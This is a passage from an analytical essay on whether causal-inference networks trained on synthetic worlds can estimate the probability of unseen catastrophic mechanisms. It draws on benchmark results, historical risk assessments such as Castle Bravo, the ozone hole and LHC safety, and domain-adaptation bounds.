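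Flaxman and colleagues tested CausalPFN and their own network on real outcomes from 124 randomized trials. In a randomized trial, the effect can be estimated by subtracting one group's average outcome from the other's, and they used this difference as the correct answer. Across the trials, its correlation with the network's estimate was 0.96 for CausalPFN and 0.85 for their own network. CausalPFN's high score shows that it can reproduce a simple calculation on real data, but not that it can find an effect that is hard to see.

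Each network also did best on the task it was trained for. When Flaxman and colleagues tested the networks on estimating the effects of all five variables in a simulated linear system, their own network reached a correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.48 for CausalPFN and 0.45 for Do-PFN. They note that the comparison is unfair to the other two networks, which require the user to name a single treatment.

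A harder test used a marketing experiment in which a shop emailed a random subset of its 42,613 customers and recorded who then visited its website. Flaxman and colleagues added a decoy column containing each customer's visit plus some noise. Changing this column could not cause a visit, but the network estimated its effect at 1.03. It estimated the email's effect at −0.01, although the experiment showed an effect of 0.22. In simulated worlds where the outcome caused a variable in the same way, the network had correctly estimated that variable's effect at almost zero.

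### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A network can also fail when the mechanism is familiar and only the question is new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, which it learned to do well. They then used an "inductive-bias probe", which gives a trained network a small amount of data from a new task and examines how it extrapolates.

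The network extrapolated as if it had learned separate shortcuts for each task. If it had learned Newton's law of gravity, it should have used the law in related physics problems. Vafa and colleagues did not hold out any mechanism, because gravity operated in every orbit the network trained on. But planets' paths are regular enough to predict without knowing the force behind them, as Kepler did before Newton.

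So even a network trained on thousands of bursting tanks might not have learned how steel fails. It could instead have learned which readings usually come before a burst in familiar tanks, and those readings might mean something else in a new design.

### Would broader training help?

Defenders of the method can reply that these networks failed because their training worlds were too narrow. Montagna and colleagues argued in 2024 that such networks perform poorly mainly on components absent from their training data, and recommended more varied training.

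There is some evidence that broader training helps. In the experiments of Deng and colleagues, the broadly trained version of AVICI scored 81.7% on polynomial mechanisms, while six traditional methods scored between 50% and 72%. Flaxman and colleagues trained another version of their network on tables with up to 64 columns instead of 15. On 64-column tables with relatively few causal links, its estimates had a correlation of 0.76 with the true effects, compared with 0.69 for the original version, and it did no worse on the smaller tables.

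Training on wider tables helped because they included the case missing from the first network's training. This is useful whenever someone can name the missing case and simulate it, as with the suspected weld. It is less clear how much variety helps with a mechanism that nobody thought to include. Stith and colleagues mention research showing that varied training worlds improve ordinary prediction, but they say nobody has yet published a study of what makes a good prior for causal networks.

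Deng and colleagues recommend the opposite approach of building a narrow set of training worlds around the data in question. Their program starts with a rough guess at the causal graph and makes 2,000 small random changes, favouring graphs that fit the data with few links. For each of the last 200 graphs, it fits equations to the data and simulates a new dataset. A network trained on these 200 datasets then infers the graph behind the original data.

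With this method, the score on the protein data rose from 62.3% to 78.9%. Starting from a random guess gave only 58.6% with 2,000 changes and 71.9% with 5,000. On random curves, the tailored network scored 91.8%, compared with 97.8% for the broadly trained one.

But tailoring cannot help with a mechanism that has never been triggered. If the program fitted its equations to 10,000 safe fillings at 60 bar, the data would contain no sign of a flaw that opens at 80 bar. At 60 bar, the simulated tanks would behave like the engineer's tank, but whether they burst at 90 bar would depend on the type of equation the programmer had chosen.

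Broader training at least allows the network to give the flaw some probability, but someone has to decide how much. Flaxman and colleagues gave the linear family a relative weight of 0.30 and several of the less common families 0.05 each. Suppose they added a family, also with a weight of 0.05, in which effects are linear up to a threshold and then jump. A table that looks linear and stays below the threshold would fit both this family and the linear one. If it ruled out all the others, a well-trained network would put the probability of a jump at 0.05/0.35, or about 14%. A weight of 0.01 would give about 3%, and a programmer might choose either weight simply to add variety.

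### Scores that would miss a wrong probability

The experiments of Deng, Sypniewski, Flaxman and their colleagues measure how well a method finds causal links or estimates average effects. None of them tests how well a method estimates the probability of a rare disaster caused by a mechanism missing from training, so a network could do well on all of them and still get that probability badly wrong.

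The score that Deng and colleagues use depends only on how a network ranks its answers, so dividing all its probabilities by 1,000 would leave the score unchanged. Halving every estimate would also leave a correlation unchanged. In simulated worlds with one direct cause, Flaxman and colleagues' network estimated an average effect of 0.66 when the true average was 1.33, even though its correlations in other simulated tests were often above 0.9.

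Their definition of an effect can also miss a threshold, because it compares only two values of each variable. If the tank's pressure usually stays within a few bar of 55, a flaw that bursts the tank at 80 bar falls far outside the comparison, and by this definition pressure has no effect on bursting. Flaxman and colleagues looked for related problems in five real datasets and found them in 3 of 149 variables. In one of these, the outcome responded only at the lowest values of the variable. Such a search can find a threshold only if the data include values on both sides of it.

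Do-PFN predicts a probability distribution over outcomes, so researchers could use it in a test where the held-out mechanism is a threshold. Because the data would contain no trace of the threshold, the score would depend on how closely the frequency of bursts in the training worlds happened to match their frequency in the test worlds.

We also can't rely on a network's error bars to reveal a bad prior. Flaxman and colleagues calculated 95% intervals by resampling the rows of each table and running the network again. In linear worlds where the direction of cause and effect could not be determined from the data, these intervals contained the true effect of a real cause only 25% of the time. Resampling shows how much an answer depends on which rows are in the table, but every resampled table goes through the same network with the same prior. Resampling the engineer's 10,000 safe fillings would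 give another 10,000 safe fillings, and the interval for a burst at 90 bar would be very narrow whether the programmer had started with 1% or 20%.

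## The historical record of mechanisms that were missed or foreseen

A researcher who simulates worlds can hold out a mechanism and then check predictions against the right answer. Scientists have sometimes faced a similar real-world test when predicting the result of something no one had done before. In four well-documented cases, later events or better calculations have shown a good deal about whether the scientists left out an important mechanism.

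### A hydrogen bomb with twice the predicted yield

On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a thermonuclear device at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of 6 to 7 megatons (millions of tons of TNT) but got 15, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*. Fallout reached several inhabited atolls and a Japanese fishing boat. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, put the number of overexposed islanders at about 665.

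Most accounts, including Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, attribute the error to the lithium in the fuel. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. About 40% of the lithium in Bravo was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers are said to have treated as nearly inert. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 into tritium, helium and another neutron, which can then make more tritium from lithium-6. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) go further and say that lithium-7 supplied most of the explosion's energy. They use Bravo as their main example of scientists who understood the theory but left a mechanism out of their model.

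Two physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the device, say this explanation is false. In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, Bates and Chadwick (2024) agree that physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. A paper published on the day of the test estimated the chance of one tritium-producing reaction at about a seventh of the modern figure for all such reactions combined. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate more than six times higher, close to today's. But when the laboratory simulated Bravo with modern programs, lithium-7 added little to the yield. The Livermore laboratory got similar results with its own programs.

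Bates and Chadwick suspect another fault in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and they doubt anyone will ever fully understand the error. Their paper omits the calculations, so outside physicists cannot check the result. Even so, two laboratories' simulations are better evidence than an explanation that nobody had tested in this way. Bravo shows that experts can be wrong by a factor of two, but it is no longer a clear case of a missed mechanism.

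The high yield was also less of a surprise than is usually claimed. Kunkle and Ristvet found that the designers, at the request of the scientists running the test, had calculated that the yield could be as large as 15 megatons and had sent them this figure 11 days before the test. By policy, planners used the maximum yield when protecting people and the most probable yield when protecting equipment. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had privately assumed an even higher limit when deciding how far away aircraft should stay, which may have saved lives.

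A correct model of lithium would not have kept the islanders safe. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that fallout would have contaminated the atolls even at the predicted yield, though less severely. The size of a mushroom cloud depends only weakly on yield, and a 7-megaton test later in the series produced a cloud not much smaller than Bravo's.

### Chlorine and the clouds over Antarctica

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

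- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step frees the chlorine atom again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. No one had yet observed this loss when Molina and Rowland worked out what reactions already studied in the laboratory would do in the stratosphere. They successfully predicted a new combination of known mechanisms.

By the early 1980s, models predicted that CFCs would destroy a few per cent of the world's ozone over many decades. In 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third in little more than a decade.

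The models had included reactions between gases but not the reactions that take place on the surfaces of cloud particles. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is normally bound up in two compounds that do not attack ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. In the Antarctic winter, the stratosphere becomes cold enough for clouds to form, and the two compounds react on the cloud particles:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

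When the Sun returns in spring, its light splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone. The 1974 cycle would be slow in the lower stratosphere, which has few of the free oxygen atoms needed for the second step. Instead, pairs of ClO molecules combine, and sunlight breaks up the product and frees the chlorine again.

Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed the cloud reactions in 1986. Other scientists attributed the ozone hole to air currents or solar activity. In 1987, research aircraft flew into the hole and found high levels of chlorine monoxide (ClO) where ozone was low, which strongly favoured the chlorine explanation.

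This case is hard to classify as a success or a failure. Molina and Rowland identified the right chemical more than ten years before anyone found the ozone hole, but the models that followed were badly wrong about where the damage would occur and how fast. Omitting a mechanism from the models was not disastrous, partly because the ozone loss grew over several years while scientists were measuring it. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987 and later tightened the limits. The owners of a tank that bursts at 80 bar would have no such period to discover the missing mechanism.

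### Could a bomb ignite the air?

During the Second World War, some Manhattan Project physicists worried that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough for nitrogen nuclei to fuse, a reaction nobody had observed. If the reaction released enough energy to heat the surrounding air in turn, it could spread through the whole atmosphere.

In August 1946, a year after the first bomb test, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote a report giving reasons for thinking that a nuclear bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. They compared the energy that air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose. Fusion heats the nuclei, which pass some of their energy to electrons, and the electrons radiate it away. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than radiation removes it.

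The rate of fusion depends on the cross section, which measures how large a target the nuclei present to one another. No one had measured it for nitrogen, so the three physicists assumed that nuclei would react whenever they came into contact. This gave a cross section of 2 barns, or 2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres. They also chose a high figure for the energy released in each reaction.

Even on these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions was likely. At about 100 billion degrees, however, the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres, and in such a large fireball the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light.

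The physicists did not need a prior for the unknown cross section, because their conclusion held for every value up to 2 barns. An engineer can sometimes do the same. If she could show that the tank would hold at 90 bar even with the longest crack that would fit in its wall, she would not need to know the probability that the weld had a crack.

But this calculation covered only the mechanism the physicists had thought of. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller admitted a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and recommended further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Livermore published a more thorough analysis, concluding that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. To ignite, the oceans would need about 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen,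 and a 20-million-megaton bomb.

The later analysis is much better evidence for the 1946 conclusion than the fact that the first test did not ignite the air. If the test had carried a 1% risk of ignition, the world would have had a 99% chance of surviving it. Its survival therefore reduced the odds that such a risk existed by only about 1%.

### Collisions that had already happened

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) was built to collide protons at higher energies than any earlier accelerator. Before it started, critics feared that it might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others worried about strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary nuclei into more strangelets, or about a bubble of lower-energy vacuum that would expand at the speed of light.

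CERN, the laboratory that operates the LHC, asked a group of physicists to review these dangers. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, pointed out that cosmic rays had been producing similar collisions for billions of years. More than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with energies equivalent to the LHC's or higher have struck the Earth since it formed. The physicists expected about 10¹⁷ collisions in each of the LHC's two main detectors, so the Earth has been through the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes, and the Sun about a billion.

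It is as if the engineer learned that other factories had already run thousands of similar tanks at 90 bar. Those tests would have reached the trigger, which her own fillings at 60 bar did not. They would also count against causes of bursting that no one had thought of, because a tank that survives 90 bar has survived every mechanism that operates at that pressure. The calculation about burning air could not provide evidence against causes no one had thought of.

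The argument works only if the cosmic-ray collisions resemble the LHC's in every way that affects the danger, but they differ in how fast the particles they create move. When a cosmic ray hits a particle at rest, anything it creates continues at close to the speed of light. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on, so a new particle could be moving slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, examined whether this difference mattered for black holes. Physicists expect any microscopic black hole to evaporate almost at once by emitting Hawking radiation, but no experiment had directly detected this radiation. Giddings and Mangano therefore assumed that the black holes were stable and asked what would stop the fast ones made by cosmic rays.

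An electrically charged black hole loses energy as it passes through matter. The Earth would stop the lighter ones and the Sun would stop the heavier ones, so the survival of both shows that charged black holes are harmless. A neutral black hole, however, would hit something only about once on average while crossing the Earth, and even the Sun would not stop it. The survival of the Earth and the Sun is therefore no evidence about a slow, neutral black hole from the LHC.

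Giddings and Mangano dealt with this case by studying white dwarfs, the dense remains of stars, which can stop neutral black holes. The danger depends on the distance below which extra dimensions would make gravity stronger. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the Sun's natural lifetime to grow dangerous inside the Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. The two ranges overlap, so no dangerous case remains. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars.

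Only some white dwarfs are suitable, because a strong magnetic field can slow cosmic rays before they reach the star. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis of the controversy, recounts that Giddings and Mangano found eight with a suitable mass, magnetic field and age. By their calculations, each should have produced and stopped many black holes if such objects existed.

Using the Earth's survival as evidence has another problem. Even if collisions often destroyed planets, anyone able to study the question would live on a planet that had survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when an American accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), had already been running for five years based on a safety report that ignored the problem. Tegmark and Bostrom instead based their argument on when planets form. If such disasters were common, most observers would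 live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. Using this and other evidence, they put the risk from accelerators at less than 1 in a trillion per year.

The LHC first collided protons in 2009, and none of the feared disasters has followed. As with the first atomic test, the outcome adds little to the safety argument physicists had before they switched the collider on.

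### If the safety argument is wrong

The flaw in the RHIC report made no difference in the end, but Ord and colleagues use it to show why we cannot take a very small probability at face value. An expert's estimate is the probability of disaster if the expert's argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

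Suppose a report estimates the probability of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The possibility that the argument is sound then contributes about one in a billion to the overall probability, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

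According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. Even if we replace one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰, the overall probability falls by only about 0.1%.

The result depends much more on the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Here the report's estimate is still one in a billion and the chance of a flaw 1 in 1,000:

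| Probability of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall probability | Share due to a possible flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.999% |

Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what number belongs in the first column. Because a failed safety argument is not evidence of danger, it leaves us with whatever probability we would have given the disaster without it, which for an untriggered mechanism is the prior. The formula therefore shows how much a safety argument can reduce our estimate of the risk, but not how probable the mechanism itself is.

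Ord and colleagues apply the formula to the LHC to find what would make the risk acceptable. With a world population of 6.5 billion, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows a probability of disaster of about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument. A physicist could answer that most flaws would be harmless, since a mistake in a calculation about white dwarfs does not make stable black holes any more likely to exist. That answer is reasonable, but it is also a judgement about the first column.

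Several independent arguments can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed one. If three arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 1 in a billion. But if there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of a mistake that undermines all three, they are at least 10,000 times more likely to all be wrong.

Two of the arguments about black holes are connected in a way that may be helpful. Ellis and colleagues explain that a black hole would lose its charge by a process very similar to Hawking radiation. If physicists are wrong about the radiation, they are probably wrong about the loss of charge too, so a stable black hole would stay charged and the Earth or the Sun would stop it. The reviews were less independent, because Mangano co-wrote both the detailed study and CERN's report. Ord and colleagues recommend having a separate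 team argue that the danger is real.

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula would not forbid everything, even though we cannot be completely certain that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and we should accept the one-in-a-billion estimate, the remaining 10% would raise the overall probability to about 1 in 10 million.

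### Estimating how often arguments fail

To use the formula, we need some idea of how often safety arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into a wrong theory, an inadequate model and a mistake in the calculations. The chance that it is sound is then:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

The RHIC safety report's argument about strangelets had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far above the report's estimate of at most 2 in a billion per year for the disaster itself.

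Ord and colleagues knew of no reliable statistics on calculation errors in risk assessments, so they looked for comparable figures elsewhere. One study of medical journals estimated that 0.1% to 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

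These figures suggest that a 1 in 1,000 chance of some error is optimistic, but they don't measure how often assessors omit an important mechanism. A rounding error rarely leads an assessor to judge a dangerous machine safe, while an omitted mechanism can do so even if every calculation is correct. Retraction counts also exclude omissions that nobody has discovered.

To count missed mechanisms directly, researchers would have to start with a list of risk assessments chosen before anyone knew how they turned out. They would follow each system for years and record whether it failed through a mechanism the assessors had left out. They would also need a rule for cases like ozone depletion, where scientists identified the cause but missed the reactions that made it so severe. The count would still miss any omitted mechanism that was never triggered.

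### Why famous cases cannot supply the rate

The four well-known cases cannot replace such a count, because no one drew them at random. People remember them because of how they turned out or because so much was at stake. If we counted Castle Bravo and the ozone hole as failures and the other two cases as successes, Laplace's rule would give a probability of (2 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 50%, that the next assessment will miss an important mechanism, but the way the cases were selected makes this figure meaningless.

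Suppose 20 of 1,000 risk assessments miss a mechanism that later causes an accident. Historians write about 15 of these accidents but only 5 of the other 980 assessments. In their books, 75% of the cases are failures, although the true rate is 2%. Historians could have written the same books if 200 of the 1,000 assessments had missed something, but most of the resulting accidents were minor and soon forgotten. We therefore cannot determine from the books whether the true rate is 2% or 20%.

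The bias can also hide failures. If Tegmark and Bostrom had not examined the RHIC report, historians might have counted the report as a success, since the accelerator ran for years without harm. The problem is worse for the largest catastrophes, because if a bomb had ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to record it. The absence of such cases from history is therefore weak evidence that the risks were small.

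Even the cause of a famous error can be uncertain. Ord and colleagues cite Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old as an example of a failed theory. He calculated this from the rate at which the Earth loses heat, before anyone had discovered radioactivity, which produces heat inside it. But some geophysicists now think his larger mistake was to assume that heat moves through the interior only by conduction, an assumption his former assistant John Perry challenged in 1895. As with lithium-7 at Castle Bravo, the famous mechanism may not have been the main cause of the error. A researcher who counted missed mechanisms from standard accounts could therefore attribute failures to the wrong causes.

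## What a good synthetic benchmark score supports about real catastrophes

The famous historical cases are real, but they are not a random sample. For a synthetic benchmark, a programmer can draw as many random worlds as she likes, but she has to choose the distribution they come from. Getting from a good score on those worlds to a claim about a real tank takes an argument with several steps.

### From the score to the tank

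1. The predictor had a low average loss on the benchmark's test worlds.
2. The test worlds were numerous and independent enough to show that its average loss would stay low on further worlds from the same benchmark.
3. Real systems resemble the benchmark's worlds in every way that affects the loss.
4. A predictor with a low average loss on real systems gives roughly the right probability to a catastrophe.

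If all four premises are true, we can trust the predictor's figure for the tank. Anyone can check the score by running the test again, and can use ordinary statistics to work out how many worlds are enough. Premise 4 is doubtful for rare events because of how scores work. But the benchmark cannot test premise 3, because every test world comes from the benchmark, and adding more of them would not show how closely the benchmark resembles reality.

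### When reality has a different mix

Premise 3 asks for more than we need. Suppose only that no mechanism is more than W times as probable in reality as in the benchmark. Let q(m) be the probability of mechanism m in the benchmark, p(m) its probability in reality, and ℓ(m) the predictor's average loss on it. Since p(m) is at most W × q(m) and losses are never negative:

real loss = Σ p(m) ℓ(m) ≤ Σ W q(m) ℓ(m) = W × benchmark loss

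Here m has to include everything about a world that affects the loss, such as its noise and the data that the predictor sees.

In this example, the loss is the probability that the predictor gave to the wrong outcome:

| Type of mechanism | Share of benchmark | Share of real systems | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 95% | 50% | 0.01 |
| Threshold | 5% | 50% | 0.30 |

Thresholds are ten times as common in reality as in the benchmark, so W is 10. The benchmark loss is 0.0245, so the bound limits the real loss to 0.245. The real loss is 0.155. If the benchmark loss had been 0.1 or more, the bound would have been useless, because this kind of loss cannot exceed 1.

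A single rare mechanism can make W very large. *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2015) therefore also uses averages of the ratio p(m)/q(m). One version multiplies the square root of the benchmark error by the square root of the average squared ratio. Suppose a mechanism occurs in 1 in 10,000 benchmark worlds and 1 in 100 real systems, and the predictor errs on 1% of benchmark worlds. W is then 100, so the simple bound allows an error rate of 100% on real systems, while the averaged bound limits it to about 14%.

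These bounds hold even if the benchmark does not match reality, as long as it does not make any real mechanism too rare. If the benchmark gives equal shares to 20 types, and every real system belongs to one of those types and resembles the benchmark's worlds of that type, then W cannot exceed 20 whatever the real shares are. A programmer can therefore get a bound without knowing anything about those shares.

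This does not help much with the flaw in the weld. If half of the simulated tanks have the flaw and nothing in the data indicates which, the best possible prediction is 50% for every tank, which gives a log loss of 0.69 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). If only 1% of the simulated tanks have the flaw, the best possible loss falls to 0.056 nats, but W rises to 50 if half of real tanks have it.

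If the benchmark never generates a mechanism, q(m) is zero, and no finite W can make W × q(m) as large as p(m). Germain and colleagues handle such cases by adding a remainder, which is the real probability of cases outside the benchmark multiplied by the worst loss on them. They call it "hardly conceivable" to estimate the error there without extra assumptions. If 1% of real tanks have linings that react with a contaminant, and no simulated tank does, the remainder can be as high as 0.01 if the worst loss is 1. Even with a remainder that small, the predictor could be wrong about every one of those tanks, and they might include all the tanks that burst. With log loss the remainder has no upper limit, because a predictor can give the true outcome a probability arbitrarily close to zero. The 1% figure also has to come from outside the benchmark.

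Germain and colleagues show that disagreement within a committee of rules can warn of error. The members' average error equals half the rate at which two randomly chosen members disagree, plus the rate at which both are wrong. The engineer can measure disagreement about 90 bar without filling the tank. But if all the members learned from worlds without thresholds, they may all wrongly agree that the tank will hold.

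### A single rule for both worlds

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a different bound, which does not require the ratio W. Their typical problem is a spam filter that has learned from one group of users and must now work for someone who gets very different email. Translated to benchmarks, and leaving out a term for sampling error, their bound is:

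real error ≤ benchmark error + D + λ

Any two rules that the learner might choose disagree at some rate on the benchmark's inputs and at some rate on real ones. D is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of rules. λ is the lowest total error that any one of these rules can achieve, adding its error on the benchmark to its error in reality.

Suppose every tank, simulated or real, bursts at 80 bar and above, but the simulated fillings stop at 60 bar and the real ones will be at 90. The rules "the tank never bursts" and "the tank bursts at 80 bar and above" agree on every simulated filling and disagree on every real one, so D is 1 and the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 100%. The second rule is correct for both simulated and real tanks, so λ is zero, but the learner has no way to find it.

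Now suppose that half of the fillings in both worlds are at 60 bar and half at 90, but the simulated tanks are sound and the real ones have the flaw, so only the real ones fail at 90 bar. D is zero because the mix of pressures is the same. Any rule must be wrong about the 90-bar fillings in one world or the other, so λ is one half. The predictor "always holds" makes no errors on the benchmark but is wrong about half of the real fillings.

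Researchers can estimate D without any real outcomes, roughly by training a classifier to tell simulated inputs from real ones. To estimate λ, they need real outcomes, which for an untriggered mechanism are the bursts no one has seen. Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in their own applications, which is reasonable for email, since people largely agree about what counts as spam.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows that a learner needs both similar inputs in the two worlds and a rule that suits both, even if the same law connects inputs to outcomes in each. So the engineer may be right that steel obeys one law at every pressure and still be unable to extrapolate from 60 bar to 90. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that bounds of this kind inevitably include a measure of the distance between the two worlds.

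### Rare events and average scores

Premise 2 is harder to satisfy when the events are rare. By the rule of three, supporting a probability below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent cases with no event, or about 47,000 with one event. A programmer can easily simulate that many tanks, but there are not 30,000 independent real plants about to run under untried conditions. If W is 10, the programmer needs even more simulations, about 300,000 worlds without an error, to show that the real error rate is below 1 in 10,000. When the question concerns new types of mechanism, each type counts as only one case.

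Average scores also hide large errors about small probabilities. Suppose 1 in 10,000 plants of a certain kind will have an accident. One forecaster says 1 in 10,000 for every plant, and a second says 1 in a million. The second forecaster's average extra log loss per plant is:

0.0001 × ln(0.0001/0.000001) + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999/0.999999) ≈ 0.00036 nats

A forecaster can lose little on the log score while badly underestimating the risk of a rare catastrophe. If the chance of an accident at a plant is 1 in 10,000, a forecaster who puts it at 1 in a million loses an average of about 0.00036 nats per plant. Someone who gives heads a probability of 60% on a fair coin loses about 0.020 nats per toss, more than 50 times as much. Yet if an accident costs $1 billion, the first forecaster puts the expected cost per plant at $1,000 when it is really $100,000.

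A test with 1,000 plants has a 90% chance of containing no accident, in which case the second forecaster scores slightly better. The expected difference between the forecasters' scores reaches twice its standard error only at roughly 65,000 plants. Squared error is even less sensitive, since the second forecaster's average disadvantage is only about 1 in 100 million. Premise 4 therefore fails for rare catastrophes, because a predictor can have almost the best possible average loss and still be wrong about their probability by a factor of 100.

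Simulation can partly solve this problem. An experimenter who wrote the simulation's equations can often calculate the correct probability and compare it with the predictor's answer without waiting for an accident. A benchmark for rare hazards should report the ratio of the two probabilities separately from the average score. However, the calculated probability is correct only for the benchmark.

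### Why failure tells us more than success

Suppose a predictor that has never trained on thresholds has an average loss of 0.3 on them. If thresholds make up at least 10% of real systems, its average loss on real systems is at least 0.03, however well it does on everything else. This conclusion only requires us to assume that thresholds are reasonably common. If the predictor does well on thresholds instead, we learn that this part of its loss is small, but to conclude that its total loss is small, we have to assume something about every other mechanism it might be used to predict.

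Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that a method can handle new types of mechanism. If it can, it would pass a particular held-out test 90% of the time. If it can't, it would still pass half the time because the held-out type resembles those it trained on. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises our probability from 20% to 31%, while a failure lowers it to about 5%. Further passes on similar types would add less than the first, because the same resemblance could explain them all.

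The asymmetry is greatest when the data contain no trace of the mechanism. Suppose the tanks in two benchmarks produce the same records below 60 bar, but 3% burst at 90 bar in the first benchmark and 30% in the second. A predictor that always gives 3% gets the best possible score on the first benchmark but loses an extra 0.46 nats per tank on the second. One that always gives 30% gets the best possible score on the second but loses an extra 0.25 nats per tank on the first. Each predictor succeeds on one benchmark, and the records don't show which benchmark is more like the real world. Failure here is not strong evidence against a method either, since the method may only have learned a different frequency.

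*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about language models. It finds that no learning algorithm can make discoveries under the assumptions of a standard theory of why such models state falsehoods. To make discovery possible, it has to add the assumption that true statements lie on a small "frontier" of conjectures, with a vast number of falsehoods beyond. How much a model can discover then depends on the frontier, just as a predictor's success depends on the benchmark's mix of mechanisms.

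### The best case for transfer

Defenders of synthetic training can answer that real mechanisms obey the same physics as good simulations and reuse a limited number of parts, such as thresholds, feedback loops, delays and leaks. Even the ozone hole came from familiar kinds of chemical reactions, which took place on cloud particles. If every real mechanism is a combination of parts that the simulator contains, then no real mechanism is completely outside the benchmark, even if nobody has thought of that combination.

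A simulator with 50 parts can make 19,600 different combinations of three, so a million random worlds would include each about 51 times. A predictor that learned how the parts behave would not need to see every combination. Ben-David and colleagues similarly expect parts of speech and expressions of sentiment to stay largely stable from one kind of text to another, because these depend on general properties of language.

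The argument gets weaker as mechanisms get more complicated. Suppose each part is at most twice as common in reality as in the benchmark, and parts occur independently in both. Then W is at most 8 for three parts and at most 1,024 for ten. Real parts may also be correlated in ways the simulator omits, as when two safety valves share a power supply. Current networks also do much worse on new combinations of familiar parts than we would expect from the argument.

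Some discoveries may need more than recombination. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, uses Einstein's general theory of relativity to argue that AI systems lack a way to generate new explanatory hypotheses. He claims that theories that treat creativity as data compression cannot explain discoveries made with very few observations. Relativity is only one case, and an unusually difficult one. A burst tank is much more likely to involve a known law of fracture than to require a new physical theory. The case for transfer from synthetic benchmarks to real catastrophes is therefore strongest when the mechanism follows from known laws, as the flaw in the weld does, and weakest when it doesn't.

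### Leaving out types and swapping simulators

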